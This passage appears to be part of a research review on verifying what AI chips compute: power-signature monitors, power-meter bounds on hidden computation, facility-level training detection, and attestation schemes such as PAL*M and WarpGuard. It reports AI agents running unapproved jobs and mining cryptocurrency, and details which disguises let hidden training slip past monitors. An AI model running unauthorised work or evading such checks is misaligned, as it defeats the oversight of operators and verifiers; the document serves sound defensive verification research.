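Kimpson mainly recommends that the verifier witness the recording and make sure the operator cannot train during it. The verifier needs to know that the code it has seen is the code that is running, and that nothing else is running beside it, which is harder than watching a screen. Scher and Thiergart thought it unclear how much access that would take.

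The verifier should also record the reference over several sessions. In a side experiment, Kimpson fitted a model to windows from about four minutes of decode on one day, and it flagged 11% of the rest of the same run and 29% of decode from other days. The full reference, which covered several days, flagged only 5 of 850 decode windows, each the first window of a run. The signature of decode therefore seems stable over a few days, but the experiment was too short to test for changes over months, such as those from new software or ageing hardware.

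Finally, the verifier should test the monitor on work whose type is known. Running permitted work that was not in the reference can reveal gaps in the reference, and running training can show whether the monitor fails to detect it. A single run of undisguised training would have exposed the silent failure with idle time, because that monitor flagged only 0.17% of it and a working one flagged all of it. But undisguised training is so unlike inference that even a badly compromised monitor may flag it. In one of the tests with training in the reference, the monitor flagged more than 99% of undisguised training but none of the hardest hidden run.

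A useful test case must therefore resemble the declared work about as closely as the hidden work would. This somewhat reduces the signature check's advantage over classification, because the verifier has to imagine some disguises to test the check, even though it can build the check without them.

Baker and colleagues have proposed recording the permitted work on the verifier's own chips, so that the operator would have no opportunity to interfere. The recording would then have to work as a reference for the operator's chips too. Kimpson did not test this, and classifiers have had problems with unfamiliar hardware, so it may not.

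Kimpson compares the reference to the template used in nuclear warhead verification. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, describe two ways to confirm that an object is a warhead without revealing its design. Inspectors can check general attributes, such as whether it contains more than 2 kilograms of plutonium, or they can compare its radiation with a template, which is a recording from a reference warhead that they believe to be real. Workload classification resembles the attribute method, and the signature check resembles the template method.

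According to Yan and Glaser, experts generally consider templates harder to cheat, and best suited to inspecting many items of the same type. The most fundamental difficulty is proving that the reference warhead is genuine. Inspectors could pick it at random from warheads on deployed missiles, since a country is presumably unwilling to rely on missiles with fake warheads. Similarly, they could pick GPUs at random and record them while the GPUs serve real customers. But a GPU can serve customers and train a model at the same time, so random selection would give less assurance than it does with warheads.

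### What an alarm means

An alarm from the signature check means that the GPU did something unlike its declared work, but not necessarily that it was training. Kimpson also ran undeclared non-AI work, such as multiplying large matrices and moving data through memory. The monitor was in alarm for 99.8% of that time, while the classifier raised no alarms. Hidden training, undisguised training and non-AI work all scored between 0.66 and 0.71, so the score can't be used to tell them apart.

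This broad sensitivity could be useful to an AI company. ROME's agent was mining cryptocurrency, which a detector built only to find training would probably miss. On a GPU reserved for inference, the signature check would probably flag mining because mining would resemble neither inference nor idle time, but Kimpson did not test this. ROME's servers were also running reinforcement learning, so a reference for them would have had to cover a far wider range of permitted work than Kimpson's.

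An alarm also doesn't prove that anybody trained a model. In one of Kimpson's runs, the GPU ran the training computations but discarded every update to the weights, so it produced no new model. The check still flagged every window, as it did for real training.

A verifier who wants to know what type of work caused an alarm could apply a second detector, such as a classifier or a model fitted only to recordings of training. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes a model fitted only to training. Its results can also be ambiguous, since training BERT, an older type of language model, fell close to the boundary between what it recognized as training and what it did not.

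Kimpson suggests treating an alarm as nuclear inspectors treat an anomaly. The IAEA (2022), the UN agency that inspects nuclear sites, defines an anomaly as an unusual condition that might result from the diversion of nuclear material. The term also covers problems that prevent the agency from reaching a conclusion about a country. Examples include a significant difference between the recorded and measured amounts of material, signs of tampering with the agency's equipment, and a refusal to let inspectors in. An anomaly leads to an investigation, which may find an innocent cause. In the case of a GPU alarm, the operator might have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from the declaration.

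What an investigation requires depends on who the verifier is. A company's security team can look up which job was running and read its code within minutes. A foreign inspector might need to see the code that the signature check was supposed to keep private. Scher and Thiergart list this among their open questions, along with how often inspectors should be allowed to investigate. If false alarms are frequent, the operator may give inspectors almost as much access as it would have without the check.

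### Can agents declare their work in advance?

Kimpson notes that unusual behaviour is hard to detect when the range of permitted behaviour is open-ended. *Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) discusses a similar approach in network security, where software detects intruders by flagging departures from normal traffic. A treaty can avoid this difficulty by requiring operators to declare every workload, so that any undeclared workload is a violation. This suits a cluster that serves a few models to customers much better than it suits research agents, which may choose their next job only after seeing the results of the last one, as in the Athanor campaign.

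The agents could instead declare each job shortly before starting it. Some nuclear facilities make similar reports, which the IAEA calls mailbox declarations. A fuel factory might report its receipts, shipments and material in process to a secure electronic mailbox every day, so that inspectors who arrive at short notice can compare the reports with what they find. Athanor's journal of requested jobs could serve the same purpose.

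But a written declaration does not give the verifier a signature, so somebody would still have to record each new type of job under supervision. Athanor's agents submitted 500 jobs in 104 hours, about one every 12 minutes. Many probably had similar signatures, but nobody has measured how many recordings such a campaign would require. Kimpson tested only three kinds of declared work with one model, and did not examine how the reference would grow with a longer declaration.

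If the verifier saved time by using the first few minutes of each job as its reference, the agent could include unapproved work from the start, and that work would become part of the reference. Short recordings are also unreliable, as Kimpson's four-minute reference showed.

Another option is to declare broad categories, such as fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and evaluation, and record typical examples of each. The reference would then include recordings of training. In Kimpson's experiment, such recordings counted as corruption because the declaration did not include training. On a research cluster, they would accurately represent permitted work, but the monitor would be just as unable to detect an unapproved training run.

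A verifier might also build references from smaller parts. Almusaddar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *ShadowScope* to detect attacks that interfere with a program while it runs on a GPU. They argue that a single recording of a whole program is a fragile reference, because other programs, different inputs and scheduling changes can shift or stretch the signal. So they divide the program into segments, such as individual kernels, and check each against its own reference. The program also leaves small markers in the GPU's counters at the start and end of each segment, so the checking software can line up the signals and choose the right reference.

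On two Nvidia GPUs, ShadowScope detected up to 100% of the attacks its team tried, with false-positive rates as low as 0% under controlled conditions. Since AI programs share many of the same kernels, a library of reference recordings might cover new jobs without a new recording for each. The library would still not distinguish an approved training run from an unapproved one, because both could consist entirely of segments already in it. Almusaddar and colleagues also assume that the program being checked is trustworthy and that someone else is attacking it, but an agent that writes its own programs would also control the markers.

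For a cluster like Athanor's, the most practical declaration may be that a GPU is idle whenever the journal lists no job for it. The verifier would then need a reference only for idle time, no matter how varied the agents' research is. However, it would miss unapproved work within a declared job. The reference would also need care, because idle time was less stable than decode in Kimpson's recordings. The check flagged 0.1% of idle windows one day and 9% the next.

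Some proposals avoid the need for signatures by saving evidence of everything a cluster does and examining it later. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, devices on the network record the data passing between machines, and the operator commits to those records so that it cannot change them. The verifier then examines a random sample in an isolated facility. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) also aims to let an operator prove that a cluster ran no undeclared workloads, but it does not address which workloads should be allowed.

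## How much hidden computation a power meter can rule out

Some rules depend on the amount of computation as well as its type. A US executive order, for example, temporarily required developers to report models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues examine how well a power meter could help enforce such a rule. They assume that the meter can be trusted and that the declared work ran, and ask how much undeclared work the same chip could also have done.

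### Why equal power can mean unequal computation

The team models a chip's power draw as

$$P = rF + P_0$$

where $P$ is the total power in watts, $F$ is the number of arithmetic operations per second, and $r$ is the energy that each operation takes, in joules. $P_0$ is the overhead, the power that goes to things other than computing, such as leakage current and cooling.

The meter measures only $P$. Suppose two GPUs each have an overhead of 80 watts. The first does $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second at 2.0 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, and the second does $2.0 \times 10^{14}$ at 1.2 picojoules each. The arithmetic takes 240 watts on both, so both meters read 320 watts. But in an hour the first GPU completes $4.3 \times 10^{17}$ operations and the second $7.2 \times 10^{17}$.

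Real chips vary by more than this. Kimpson and colleagues tested 60 combinations of number format, data and memory use on an Nvidia A100, and the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules. The number format mattered most, changing the energy by a factor of 13.5 on its own, because numbers with more bits need larger circuits. The data changed it by a factor of 1.9, because a circuit uses energy when its bits change, and the location of the data in memory changed it by only 4%. The team could not control the chip's voltage, which it expects to add a factor of about 1.5. Even within fp16, a 16-bit format common in AI, the energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

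### An energy limit and a capacity limit

The team defines $\beta$ as the largest amount of hidden computation that a power recording cannot rule out, divided by the most computation the chip could have done in the same time in the declared number format. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the verifier can rule out hidden computation that exceeds a tenth of that maximum. Two limits determine $\beta$.

The first comes from energy. Let $h$ be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. If each declared operation could honestly take anything from $r_{\text{low}}$ to $r_{\text{high}}$, the verifier has to accept a total based on $r_{\text{high}}$, and cannot account for the difference if the work really took less. Uncertainty about the overhead, $\Delta P_0$, adds to the unexplained energy. The amount of hidden work that this energy could pay for depends on $r_{\text{hidden}}$, the least energy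 that a hidden operation could take:

$$\beta_{\text{energy}} = \frac{h\,(r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}}) + \Delta P_0 / F_{\max}}{r_{\text{hidden}}}$$

Here $F_{\max}$ is the chip's top speed in the declared format.

The second limit is capacity, because the hidden work has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free:

$$\beta_{\text{capacity}} = (1 - h)\,\gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is the chip's top speed in the hidden work's number format divided by its top speed in the declared one.

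For any value of $h$, $\beta$ is the smaller of the two limits. More declared work lowers the capacity limit. It also raises the energy limit, because the uncertainty grows with the amount of energy used. The worst case for the verifier is therefore where the two limits are equal.

For fp16 work on the A100, the measurements give an energy limit of about $2.14h + 0.26$. The chip can process 8-bit integers twice as fast as fp16 numbers, so the capacity limit is $2(1-h)$. The two limits are equal, at 1.16, when the declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity ($h = 0.42$).

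The hidden computation on a chip could exceed the chip's whole capacity because $\beta$ measures capacity in declared-format operations. In the 58% of the time that remains free, the chip could do 8-bit operations at twice the fp16 rate, completing 1.16 times as many operations as it could do in fp16 over the whole period.

### What further checks would achieve

The figure of 1.16 is an upper bound because it combines the worst value of every uncertain quantity, and there may be no real job that reaches all of them at once. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested how much undeclared work an A100 could do while its total energy stayed within the range they would accept from honest work. The most they achieved was 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The declared work in that test used 0.22, so the chip did nearly twice as many undeclared operations as declared ones. The true worst case for a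 verifier with a power meter therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

Both figures assume that the verifier has checked the number format of the declared work. Without that check, the energy per operation could vary by a factor of 25 instead of 2. The table shows how the upper bound falls as the verifier learns or assumes more, with each row adding to the ones above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Upper bound on $\beta$ |
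|---|---|
| The total energy and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy that the declared work takes, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work takes at least as much energy per operation as a real language-model layer | 0.071 |
| The overhead is that of a chip in use, not a cold one | 0.059 |

By re-running the declared work on trusted hardware, the verifier can measure its energy use instead of assuming a wide range. The remaining uncertainty is how much the verifier's chip differs from the operator's. Three more A100s agreed with the first to within 2–3%. The bound of 0.34 assumes a gap of 0.05 picojoules per operation. With a gap of 0.2, which might be more realistic for chips from different makers, the bound would be about 0.54.

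This step also depends on knowing the clock speed of the operator's chip, because a faster clock needs a higher voltage, which raises the energy per operation. A verifier who re-runs the work without knowing the clock speed gets a $\beta$ of about 1, hardly better than before. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that the chip could sign its own clock readings, the facility could fix its clock speeds, or an antenna near the rack might pick up the frequency. None of these methods is ready for use, so no verifier can currently get $\beta$ as low as 0.34.

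The last two rows rest on assumptions about the hidden work. The first, that the work is useful, accounts for most of the improvement. The operations that used the least energy in the experiments took 0.51 picojoules each, but they computed nothing useful. A layer of a trained language model, working on real text, took at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, so the same unexplained energy would power only a fifth as many operations. But the team tested only two configurations of one such layer, and some other useful computation might take less energy. The final assumption, that a working chip cannot have the overhead of a cold one, seems safer but lowers the bound only slightly. Most of the remaining bound comes from uncertainty about the overhead, and measuring the overhead directly could halve the bound again, to 0.030.

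A verifier might also assume that the hidden work uses fp16, which is reasonable if the concern is secret training of a frontier model. This assumption alone would lower the bound from 1.16 to 0.66. If the verifier could also re-run the declared work at a known clock speed, the assumption would lower the bound from 0.34 to 0.23.

A cluster of 50,000 A100s running at full speed for 90 days could do about $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ fp16 operations. If the bounds for one chip applied to the whole cluster, a $\beta$ of 1.16 would not rule out an unreported model above the reporting threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. A $\beta$ of 0.34 would limit hidden work to about $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and a $\beta$ of 0.059 would limit it to about $7 \times 10^{24}$. But the team has not worked out a bound for many chips that share power and cooling, so these figures only give a sense of scale.

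Even the lowest bound, 5.9% of a day's capacity, is loose for a lab watching its agents. On one GPU, that is 85 minutes of work at full speed, far more than the 15 unapproved requests in the RSIGym incident would have needed.

The measurements also leave some doubt about the bounds. All of them came from A100s, and the energy readings came from the chip's own counter. An external meter would also record power lost in conversion and used for cooling, which would widen the uncertainty about overhead. An operator who controls the voltage could also widen the range of energies per operation. However, the capacity limit uses Nvidia's published top speeds, which the team's programs did not reach. Using the speeds they did reach would lower the first bound from 1.16 to 0.91.

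### Recognizing a type and measuring an amount

These bounds look weak beside the signature check, which flagged nearly all the hidden training in Kimpson's experiment. The two results are compatible because the check relies on the timing of the power signal, while counting operations requires knowing the energy each one uses. If a training step takes two seconds, the power rises and falls every two seconds whether each operation takes 1.2 picojoules or 2.0, so a detector can recognize the rhythm without knowing which figure is correct.

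The bound on $\beta$ depends only on the total energy over a period, not on the rhythm of the power draw. Kimpson and colleagues did not check whether a detector that examines the shape of the signal would have flagged the undeclared work in their 0.41 test. They think a verifier could probably get a tighter bound from the full recording, because real chips cannot change their power draw in arbitrary ways.

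Recognizing training by the rhythm of its power draw may be enough to enforce a ban on all training. If the rule allows small training runs but forbids large ones, the inspector must also find out how large the run is.

### Finding training in a data centre's power

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues also try to identify the type of workload, but with one meter for a whole facility. A large training run should still be visible in the meter's readings because its GPUs work in step. They all compute at high power, then draw less while they exchange gradients. In the team's model, this cycle repeats about once a second.

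The team had no recordings from a real facility, so it simulated them. To simulate training, it adapted a model that Ko and Zhu had built from published measurements to study power grid stability. It had to devise its own model of inference, in which token generation causes irregular fluctuations in power and prompts cause short bursts at random times. In each simulated facility, one large job accounted for 90% of the AI workload's peak power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The detector had to decide from five minutes of readings whether the large job was training or inference.

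The rhythm of a real run drifts, because every step waits for the slowest GPU and GPUs slow down when they overheat or the network is congested. The detector therefore follows the rhythm as it changes. It cuts the recording into overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures the strength of each frequency in each frame. It then searches for a path through the frames that stays on strong frequencies without jumping around much. The score of a recording with $N$ frames is

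$$V = \frac{1}{N} \max_{k_1,\dots,k_N} \left[ \sum_{j=1}^{N} L_{k_j,j} - \sum_{j=2}^{N} |k_j - k_{j-1}| \right]$$

where $k_j$ is the path's frequency in frame $j$, counted in steps of 1/16 of a cycle per second, and $L_{k_j,j}$ is the logarithm of the power at that frequency relative to the typical level in the frame. The second sum subtracts a point for every step that the path moves. Training scores highly because one slowly changing frequency stays strong throughout. In inference, the strong frequencies change at random, so any path either loses points for jumping or passes through weak frequencies.

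With the threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows, the detector caught every run with a steady or moderately drifting rhythm and 96% of those with the most drift. A simpler test for a peak at one fixed frequency caught 98% of the steady runs but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

The detector needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. Ordinary billing meters would be far too slow, since they usually record one average every 15 minutes.

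The team tested its eight disguises at 46 settings, and the detector caught at least 95% of windows in 43 of them. It performed poorly only against extreme variation in the work per training step, the disguise that requires much more computation. The most effective form of that disguise hid 73% of windows.

A training run lasts much longer than five minutes, so a verifier can combine evidence from many windows. The team first converted each window's score into a p-value, $p$, the share of permitted windows that would score at least as high. It then multiplied together the factors

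$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000. A window that only 1% of permitted windows would match has a factor of 5, so five of them in a row are enough. On permitted work the factor averages 1, which means that the product should pass 1,000 in at most one facility in a thousand, however long the verifier watches. This assumes that false alarms in different windows are independent. In 2,000 simulated days of permitted work, the test raised three false alarms.

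Against the most effective disguise, the test caught 44% of runs within an hour and 87% within a day. Watching for longer would not catch most of the rest. In 25 of the 200 simulated runs, the detector flagged windows hardly more often than during permitted computation, so the evidence did not build up on average.

### Permitted loads that look like training

As with the signature check, an alarm may come from work that produces no trained model. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five such loads with a rhythm like that of training:

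- complete training steps whose weight updates the program throws away
- gradient calculations with no optimizer update
- a non-AI program with a training-like cycle
- a power controller that switches repeatedly between two levels
- inference requests that arrive at a regular beat

Three classifiers had each separated training from ordinary inference perfectly. When tested on these loads, all three labelled at least 97% of the recordings of every load as training.

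The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the team designed the loads to resemble training. The simulated recordings of the first load are identical to those of real training, so no classifier could have told them apart. The test therefore shows that false alarms are possible, but not how common they would be. The most likely sources of false alarms in a compliant facility are probably servers that only read prompts or that process large batches of requests, since both repeat the same computation at regular intervals. The team mentions both kinds of server but did not test them.

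The power controller has a real counterpart in the A100, whose own power management causes a fluctuation of 0.31–0.45 cycles per second on single chips whenever the load varies. This fluctuation should matter less in a large facility. The controllers of $N$ GPUs act independently, so their combined fluctuation grows roughly as $\sqrt{N}$, while the rhythm of synchronized training grows as $N$. With 10,000 GPUs, the controllers' fluctuation would be about 100 times as strong as on one GPU, and the training rhythm 10,000 times as strong.

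### Simulated and real power

The greatest weakness of the data-centre study is that all its recordings are synthetic, and the available measurements suggest that real training is more varied. The detector looks for cycles that last between 0.6 and 3.3 seconds, but *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) reports measured power swings that repeat anywhere from once a second to once every tens of seconds. The swings also vary in size. In the simulation, power drops by about 30% between computing phases, but in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), an image-generation model training on 16 servers drew between 12 and 48 kilowatts, with especially large changes during evaluation.

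*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) used power logs from three real training jobs, whose cycles lasted 10 to 16 seconds. These cycles are too slow for the range Kimpson and colleagues searched. The jobs ran on only 8 or 16 GPUs, so they may not be typical of a frontier training run. A verifier could also search for slower cycles, but would need longer frames to measure them.

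Parshall also added these logs, scaled to 16 GPUs, to real recordings from electricity meters on a university campus and at a research laboratory. A detector found the training rhythm in nearly every hour when all the GPUs were on one of the three separate wires, called phases, that bring electricity into a large building. When the GPUs were spread evenly over all three phases, the detector mostly could not pick out the rhythm from the other loads.

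Parshall set the threshold to allow about one false alarm a day. Most tests came close to that, but a few produced 7 to 13 times as many because the other loads had changed since the week used for calibration. Kimpson and colleagues calibrated their detector on simulated inference, so its false-alarm rate in a real facility could differ considerably from 1%.

Parshall's main concern is secret sites, not secret jobs at a known data centre. A site with 16 H100s would draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. Parshall suggests comparing the electricity entering a declared data centre with meter readings inside it, to show that no power is going to undeclared chips. That would address a gap in the A100 study, which considers only a chip that the verifier already monitors. It would not reduce $\beta$ for the declared chips, because even a verifier who knew exactly how much energy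 they received could not tell how many operations they performed.

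## Attestation of hardware and software

A recording of a chip's power use may not identify the program it ran, because different programs can produce similar recordings. Attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software loaded on it, provides evidence about the program itself. Chip makers sell this technology mainly to customers who want to process private data on rented computers without trusting the cloud provider.

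### From launch to signature

Current systems usually attest a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. In a confidential one, the processor encrypts the memory with keys that the server's management software never has. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have had a matching confidential mode since the H100.

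Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe how attestation works on a server that combines TDX with an H200 GPU:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a hash of its firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the firmware changes. The firmware then measures the operating system.
2. The processor puts these hashes in a report, and a separate protected program signs it with a key that Intel has certified.
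3. The GPU derives its own signing key each time it boots. It vouches for that key with a permanent identity key embedded in the chip.
4. The verifier sends the GPU a random number. The GPU returns the number along with measurements of its firmware and settings, all signed. A recording of an earlier reply would contain the wrong number.
5. The verifier follows the chain of certificates from the GPU's signing key up to Nvidia and checks that Nvidia has not revoked any of them. It then downloads Nvidia's reference values for that firmware and driver, and compares them with the measurements.
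6. The verifier checks the processor's report in the same way, using Intel's certificates and its own list of approved software.

The virtual machine and the GPU also agree on a secret key and encrypt everything they send each other. In *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential machines, each machine adds its GPU's evidence to a single combined report, so the verifier doesn't have to handle two.

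If every check succeeds, the verifier has good evidence that:

- the processor and the GPU are genuine
- the GPU is in confidential mode, with known firmware and a known driver
- the virtual machine started with exactly the approved software
- the evidence is fresh

A failed check is hard to interpret because a GPU can fail attestation without having been tampered with. According to Nvidia, a legitimate repair that switches off a faulty memory channel can change a GPU's measurements, which causes attestation to fail with some driver versions.

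### What a valid report leaves open

The report describes the machine only at launch, not what it did next, how long it ran or who gave it instructions. How much this matters depends on what the approved software can do. If the virtual machine contains only a program that serves one model, and nobody can log in to it, the launch measurement is almost enough to establish what type of work it does. If it contains a general programming environment, as a research machine normally would, the measurement is compatible with almost any job.

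In the earlier example, the researcher's approved job on Monday and the agent's unapproved copy on Tuesday would both have produced valid reports with identical measurements. An approved program that accepts instructions will also accept them from an agent. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that trusted hardware can certify that a program turned a particular input into a particular output, but people may still doubt that the program reflects what they intended.

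A valid report also doesn't mean that nobody has interfered since launch. Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run their clusters, can enter a confidential virtual machine and act there with full rights. Their system therefore adds a component to the machine's operating system that hashes each AI application as it runs. A separate service releases decryption keys only to applications that the user's policy allows, so an administrator who gets into the machine still lacks the keys.

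Releasing keys in this way lets attestation help enforce permissions. A company could encrypt its models' weights and release the key only to approved jobs, so an agent that started a different program could not load the models. This would not prevent mining, which needs none of the company's secrets. It also would not prevent a second run of an approved script, unless the policy limited how often the script could run.

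### The cost of confidential mode

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, June 2026) measures how much this protection slows AI work. It compares each workload's performance with the protection on and off, using a server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 GPUs.

| Workload | Overhead |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, with patched software | under 1% |
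| Inference on four GPUs | about 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs | about 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Inference with unsuitable software or settings | 30–40% |

The arithmetic runs at full speed. The overhead comes from encrypting communication between the processor and the GPU and between GPUs. Each command from the processor to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds with protection, compared with 3.5 without. In a synthetic test of text generation, each token took 181 commands, and protection raised the time per token from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the program bundled all the commands into one, protection added only 4% to the time.

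Bundling does not help with traffic between GPUs, which causes all of the overhead in training. If the figure for eight GPUs also held for a large cluster, a 90-day training run would take roughly 9 to 12 days longer. Asad and Grunseid did not test communication between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect with low overhead.

Schambach and colleagues found a much larger overhead on one H200. Throughput with an 8-billion-parameter model differed by 35–63% between protected and unprotected runs, and the gap was smallest when the GPU served the most requests at once. Poorly suited software may explain part of the larger overhead, but the GPU, the model and the serving software all differed from those in the Blackwell test.

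Both Blackwell researchers work at Confidential.ai. They measured speed but did not test whether the protection withstands attack. They also left out attestation time. In other measurements, on an H100, attestation took about a second per job, which is negligible for a job that runs for hours.

Confidential mode also makes it harder for a verifier to classify workloads. To stop secrets from leaking, Nvidia disables detailed profiling of kernels and restricts precise timers. Wave, which checks a model's size from kernel-level counters, would therefore probably not work. Power and utilization readings are still available, but the driver that supplies them runs inside the customer's virtual machine.

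Rahman and Tajdari could assume that a cloud customer has no control over the operating system that reads the counters. In a confidential virtual machine, the customer controls that operating system, so the cloud provider cannot trust the readings without further checks. The provider could require every customer's machine to include an approved monitoring program and use attestation to confirm that the program was present at launch. The provider would also need assurance that the customer could not stop or alter the program later.

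### Attesting an operation and its result

Two research projects from 2026 try to attest more than a machine's state at launch. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, January 2026) attests individual operations on AI models, such as training, fine-tuning, evaluation and inference. It produces a signed statement that a particular operation turned particular inputs into a particular output.

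PAL\*M runs in a confidential virtual machine. Whoever requests an operation supplies a random number, so that an old result can't be passed off as new. PAL\*M hashes the inputs as it loads them, performs the operation on the processor and GPU, and hashes the output. The processor signs a report containing the name of the operation, the random number, all the hashes and the measurement of the virtual machine. For a training job, the hashes cover the dataset, the model's design, the training settings, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the finished model. The verifier compares the hashes with reference values and doesn't need to see the model or the data.

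Large datasets complicate this because they don't fit in protected memory. They stay on an ordinary disk, where the operator could alter a record after PAL\*M had measured it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record at the moment of use. But training programs read records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result for every order. The team uses a multiset hash instead, which multiplies the records' individual hashes together:

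$$H = \prod_{i=1}^{n} h(d_i \,\|\, i) \bmod q$$

Here $d_i$ is the record at position $i$, $\|$ joins the record to its position number, $h$ is a hash function and $q$ is a very large prime. The product does not depend on the order of multiplication, so any complete pass through the dataset gives the same $H$. Including the position number reveals whether the operator has swapped one record for another.

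The prototype used TDX and one H100. The table shows PAL\*M's share of the total running time when the datasets stayed on disk.

| Operation | Share of running time |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning three models with LoRA | 1.4–2.3% |
| Evaluating the same models on a multiple-choice test | 7.7–11.2% |
| A session of 50 prompts | 3.8–11.4% |
| Preparing a dataset | 38% |
| Answering a single prompt | 46–66% |

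Hashing a record takes about 2.4 milliseconds whatever the operation, so the relative overhead depends on how much other work each record requires. Training GPT-2 took 43 milliseconds per record, while preparing the data took 4. For a single prompt, most of the overhead comes from hashing the model, which took 27 seconds for the largest one. A session spreads that time over many prompts. These figures exclude the overhead of confidential mode, because the baseline for PAL\*M was an ordinary job on the same protected machine.

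For the work it covers, PAL\*M produces a report that identifies the dataset, the settings and the resulting model, whereas a classifier only estimates whether a chip was training. Reports can form a chain that links an answer to the model that produced it and the model to its training data. A company could refuse to deploy any model whose chain did not lead back to approved data, which would make a secretly trained model less useful.

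However, PAL\*M produces evidence only for operations run through it. An operator can withhold a report, or train on a machine that doesn't use PAL\*M. The reports can therefore show that declared work happened, but not that it was the only work. A report on the agent's Tuesday job would also contain the same data and settings as Monday's report.

The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, and the team leaves training across several machines to future work. The team used a formal verification tool to check that an operator cannot forge or replay the evidence. That proof assumes that the hardware works as described and that nobody physically attacks it.

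### Attesting the path through a program

PAL\*M relies on the approved program running as written. An attacker who finds a bug may be able to make unmodified code run in an order that its developers did not intend, and a launch measurement would not reveal this. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, July 2026), from a team mostly at Nvidia, addresses the problem by recording the path that a program takes through its code.

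An AI program has a part that runs on the CPU and starts a series of kernels on the GPU. Before the program runs, the verifier builds a map of everything it may do:

$$M = (C, G, P)$$

$C$ is a graph of the permitted paths through the CPU program, and $G$ contains a similar graph for each kernel. Each point in a graph is a block of instructions, and each line between two points is a permitted jump. $P$ contains a launch rule for every place where the CPU program starts a kernel, listing which kernels it may start there and with what settings. Without these rules, the graphs would not reveal that an attacker had replaced one approved kernel with another, because the CPU program and the kernel would each still follow a permitted path.

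A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, so a record of every thread would be enormous. Threads run in groups of 32, called warps, and the threads in a warp normally execute the same instruction together. WarpGuard makes one record per warp, which cuts the amount of data by a factor of up to 32. If threads in a warp take different branches, WarpGuard records each branch separately.

The team reproduced a published attack that redirects a kernel while it runs, and WarpGuard detected the forbidden jump. The team argues that WarpGuard would also detect altered kernels, substituted kernels and changed launch settings, but did not test these cases. The prototype doesn't yet check the CPU's path, and a person has to compare the kernel launches with the rules.

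WarpGuard is also slow. In tests on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for devices such as robots, recording every block made eight AI inference programs 15.5 to 120 times slower. Recording only the start of each function made them 1.9 to 6.9 times slower but captured less detail. On a set of scientific programs, the average slowdown was 39 times when recording every block and 27 times when recording only function starts. Most of the delay comes from the tools that insert the recording code. Some CPUs have built-in tracing that adds less than 5% overhead, but Nvidia offers no public equivalent for its GPUs.

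Even a fast version would not solve the main problem with agents, which is that an agent with an account can run an approved program in the normal way, and every step will be on the map. WarpGuard might be more useful on a server that only runs inference, where training would need kernels that are not on the list. But PyTorch and similar frameworks sometimes create new kernels while a program runs, and WarpGuard cannot cover these. It also depends on the operating system and drivers being uncompromised, so it offers no protection against an agent with administrator privileges.

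### Timing tests for untrusted chips

Attestation requires the verifier to trust at least the chip and its maker. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (February 2026), Monfared, Ganji and colleagues look for evidence that does not depend on trusting the GPU or the computer around it. They are concerned that an owner could quietly switch powerful GPUs to training models. In their approach, the verifier sends the GPU a puzzle, checks the answer and measures how long it took. If the GPU is busy with something else, the answer should arrive late.

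The team tested four kinds of puzzle:

- a search for an input whose hash falls below a target
- a long chain of calculations, each of which needs the result of the one before
- a multiplication of large matrices, which occupies the same arithmetic units as AI models
- a calculation on random data that the GPU must keep in its own memory

The time a hash search takes is a noisy signal because it depends on luck. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the search takes $1/p$ attempts on average, with a standard deviation of about the same size. Averaging over $n$ puzzles reduces the relative uncertainty to about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a verifier would need about 400 puzzles to detect a 10% slowdown with reasonable confidence. The time taken by the chain of calculations is much more predictable.

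With the matrix puzzle, the verifier can check the answer using far less computation than the GPU needed to produce it. If the GPU reports that $AB = C$, the verifier picks a random vector $r$ and checks whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $2n^3$ operations, and checking the result once takes about $6n^2$. In exact arithmetic, a wrong answer passes one check with probability at most 1/2, and five checks with probability at most 1/32. In the team's test, $n$ was 32,768, so five checks would need about 2,000 times fewer operations than the multiplication.

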